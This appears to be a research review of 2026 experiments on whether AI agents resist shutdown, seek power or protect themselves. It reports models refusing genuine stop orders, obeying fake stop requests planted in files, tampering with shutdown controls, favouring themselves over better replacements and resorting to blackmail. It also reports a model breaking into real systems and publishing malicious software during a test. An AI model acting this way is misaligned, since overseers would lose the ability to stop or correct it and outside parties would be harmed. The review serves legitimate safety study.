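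Researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar test and varied the instructions. They defined compliance more strictly: a model had to immediately make the request that would shut it down, and trying to save its answers first counted as non-compliance. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs per row.

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instructions about shutdown | 7% |
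| Advance instructions to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of the last three versions. In the version where shutdown comes after the task, resisting would not help a model finish the task, but a general tendency to stay on would still give it a reason to resist. The models' compliance in that version is therefore evidence against a strong general tendency to stay on, at least in this setting.

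Gemini's written reasoning also suggested that it often misunderstood the situation. In a third of the non-compliant runs without advance instructions, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. That share was 89% in the smaller number of non-compliant runs after an instruction to allow shutdown. The researchers concluded that ambiguity explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for staying on. Palisade's own attempts to clarify the instructions had reduced resistance without eliminating it, so the exact wording matters.

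Critics replied that instrumental convergence never required a built-in survival drive. They said the thesis also covers an agent that works out, in each new task, that it can't finish if it is shut off. The disagreement is partly about how hard the problem is to fix. If an agent gets its goal from its instructions, developers can add a rule that shutdown comes first, but an agent that has acquired its own goal in training might not follow that rule.

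### Doubts about who is asking

An agent may also refuse to stop because it thinks the request is fake. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents working on programming tasks and observed how seven models responded. In the main tests, the models could check whether a request came from the real operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models did not comply in 0.8% of responses on one set of tasks, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on a third, Terminal-Bench 2.

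Biyani and colleagues also ran tests in which the agents had no way to check a request. In another test, they hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read while working. The right response was to carry on. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Didn't stop, could check | Didn't stop, couldn't check | Fake requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
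| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5 almost never obeyed a fake request, and it always stopped when a request was real and it could check. Its 23% figure when it could not check therefore looks more like caution than a wish to keep running. An observer who saw only the second column of numbers could easily have misread that figure.

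Doubt about whether the request was genuine can't explain every refusal. In tests on recordings of real developers' sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the non-compliant responses, the model put the task first. In another 18.5%, it agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which may have been a mistake. A separate AI model assigned these reasons from what the agents wrote, so they may not be the real causes.

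One of the six requests comes close to separating pursuit of the task from a general tendency to keep running. It told the agent that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the agent's changes, which removes the main task-related reason to continue but leaves any general reason to keep running. This request produced the lowest rate of non-compliance on all three sets of tasks, even though it didn't explicitly tell the agent to stop. In one case, a warning that the agent had nearly used up its computing budget had the opposite effect on Kimi, which tried to finish its fix before the budget ran out.

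In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) found much higher rates of refusal when they interrupted agents managing a computer system. The order to stop included a code the agents had received at the start. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these orders, arguing that an attacker could have stolen the code. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for a signed message, although no system for signing messages existed. The orders were genuine, but they arrived as ordinary user messages, so the agents' suspicion had some basis. These results therefore can't show whether the agents would have stopped if they had been sure the orders were genuine.

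### An agent that pushed its task too far

Some evidence comes from real incidents rather than staged conflicts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident. The models were supposed to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected, and they were not told which systems were off limits.

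The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. It looked for money, created accounts, published malicious software in a public repository, and entered a real company's database with credentials leaked by a system that had installed the software. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that agents would acquire resources in this way, but Mythos 5 did so to find the secret its task required. Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight, although each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One model broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task, and another ended its attack when it realised that its target was real.

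Anthropic's first explanation was that the models thought they were in a simulation. The September assessment instead attributes their behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but no less likely to continue. Telling it unambiguously that the internet was real stopped it from uploading the software by its original route, although in 22% of the reruns it searched for a simulated way to upload it.

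The model's own recent activity also seemed to make it more likely to continue. A reminder to attack only the named systems made it stop immediately in 90% of reruns if that was the last thing it had read. If it had taken three more turns since then, it stopped in only 40%.

These findings fit a model that pushes its task too far much better than one that keeps its options open. They don't clearly separate the two explanations, though, because the access and accounts the model sought were also useful for the task. Anthropic's conclusions also rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which in this case was a poor guide to its situation. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

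### Options that the task doesn't need

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) provide the clearest separation so far in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. For example, an agent short of computing credits could request more or take another team's, and an agent on a machine due for shutdown could ask for an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. They then changed one feature at a time, with 210 runs for each version.

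| Version | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful for the task | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 1 |

Permission is the same in the last two versions, so obedience can't explain the fall from 17 to 1. An agent that wanted extra resources or a longer life for their own sake would still have had a reason to take many of the shortcuts when they didn't help with the task. The other rows support the same reading. Vague rules more than tripled the number of shortcuts, and blocking the official procedure raised it about ninefold. A review of the 86 cases across all versions found that 83 were attempts to complete the task, and in 74 of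 those the agent had tried the official procedure first.

Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none, so the comparison mostly reflects a few models. Some shortcuts, such as leaving hidden notes for a future session, are also more closely related to keeping options open than others. In a follow-up where the procedure was blocked, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report problems instead reduced this to four, as did a clearer rule or an accepted way to report being stuck.

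Azarm and colleagues looked for a broader range of unnecessary acts, such as an agent giving itself permanent access after a routine repair. They designed tasks in which extra power could be useful but wasn't required. Across 2,800 tasks and seven models, human reviewers confirmed 40 cases of power-seeking, or 1.4%. Corrected for the automated judge's errors, rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 5.6%. When Azarm and colleagues explicitly told a model to seek power, the judge detected it every time, so the low rates probably aren't due to the judge missing obvious cases.

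The judge flagged power-seeking in 2% of tasks without a threat and in 1% when the only addition was a threat to terminate the agents for poor results. If the agents were seeking power to protect themselves, the threat should have raised that rate. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat by often going back to repair earlier failed tasks, and it said it wanted to stay above the required score. But the best way to survive was to do more of the assigned work, so this behaviour doesn't show whether the model was trying to protect itself or to do its tasks well.

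Agents that needed 16 to 20 turns for a task sought power about nine times as often as those that finished in five or fewer. Difficulty may make agents more likely to seek power. However, Azarm and colleagues think that some of the flagged actions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest rate, were mistakes caused by its tendency to imagine instructions for tasks it hadn't started. They also tuned the judge to ignore unneeded administrator privileges where using them was standard practice, which may have lowered the rates.

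### Being replaced by something better

A model's survival also stops serving its goal when a replacement would do the job better. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, put models in this situation in 1,000 scenarios about upgrading software. Each model considered the same test scores twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The replacement always scored slightly higher on average. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it played that role but switching when it played the replacement.

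The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models scored above 40%. Chance doesn't explain this pattern. A model that answered by tossing a coin would score 25%, but it would argue against its own side just as often, and Migliarini and colleagues report that this was extremely rare. When the models played the old system, they often invented drawbacks of switching that they dismissed when they played the replacement.

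This result is the strongest evidence here for something beyond task pursuit, but a model might also argue for whichever side it is assigned, as a lawyer does, without trying to survive. Researchers could test this by assigning the model to speak for a product other than itself. More reasoning reduced the bias, from 69.8% to 37.9% in one model. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models protect themselves because they have reasoned that survival is useful, since more reasoning should make that conclusion easier to reach.

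Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 models in fictional companies that planned to replace them, and many resorted to blackmail. Most still did so in a version where they had no explicit goal and the replacement shared their priorities but performed better. Some wrote that self-preservation mattered, while others doubted that the replacement shared their priorities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates these results as weak evidence of self-preservation, partly because the scenarios made a harmful act the only way for a model to preserve its goal.

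Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, set survival against a task more directly. They told agents on a grid to collect treasure, which in one version lay beyond a patch of deadly poison. Four of the eight models obeyed only a third of the time when they had to cross the poison, and three of those four had always obeyed when the path was safe. But GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed. The test doesn't fully separate concern for survival from concern for the task, because an agent that cared only about the task would also have had a reason to turn back if it expected to die before it reached the treasure.

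In another experiment, two agents were running out of energy, and each could kill the other to get more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the instructions added that it was a player in a simulation game. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models absorb survival habits from human writing. If so, a model might protect itself because people in similar stories do, without working out that survival helps it achieve its goal.

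Research at the University of California also fits this idea. Fortune (2026) reports that models acted to protect other models from shutdown, which doesn't obviously preserve their own options. The researchers suggest the models may be copying human concern for others or have a general aversion to harming other agents. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) instead links risky behaviour under threat to a self-preservation trait that researchers might be able to detect inside a model and reduce. Such a trait could also come from imitation, so finding it wouldn't show that instrumental reasoning produced it.

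### How the rate changes during training

If a general pull towards power grew steadily as training made models better at reaching goals, later versions of the same model should show a stronger pull. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this with InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 tasks about behaviour such as evading shutdown or self-copying. Another AI model judges whether each response shows the behaviour.

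The tests covered versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think from different stages of its training. The judge flagged 25% of responses after the model had learned from example answers, and 38% after further training on which of two answers was better. The last stage rewarded correct answers to problems that a computer could check, such as mathematics and programming. The rate reached 46% early in this stage but fell to 12% by the end. For a larger version of the model, the rate started at 36% and ended at 22%.

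These rates depend heavily on the judge. A second judge agreed with the first on 88% of responses from the final version but on only 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also limited the length of responses. If later versions reasoned at greater length, part of the fall might come from their running out of space before they reached a plan. The benchmark measures what models write in response to suggestive scenarios and doesn't test whether they would take an option that was useless for their task.

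Nearly all of these experiments give agents a short task and a goal in their instructions. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent with a misaligned goal from training might resist more, and that their test would miss an agent that persuaded its operator never to send a stop request. Researchers could create conditions more likely to reveal a general tendency to seek power by training models to have long-term goals, letting them finish an assigned task, and then offering them resources or influence that the task did not require. They would also need a version in which those resources were useless for the trained goal, because an agent that took useful resources might only be pursuing that goal.
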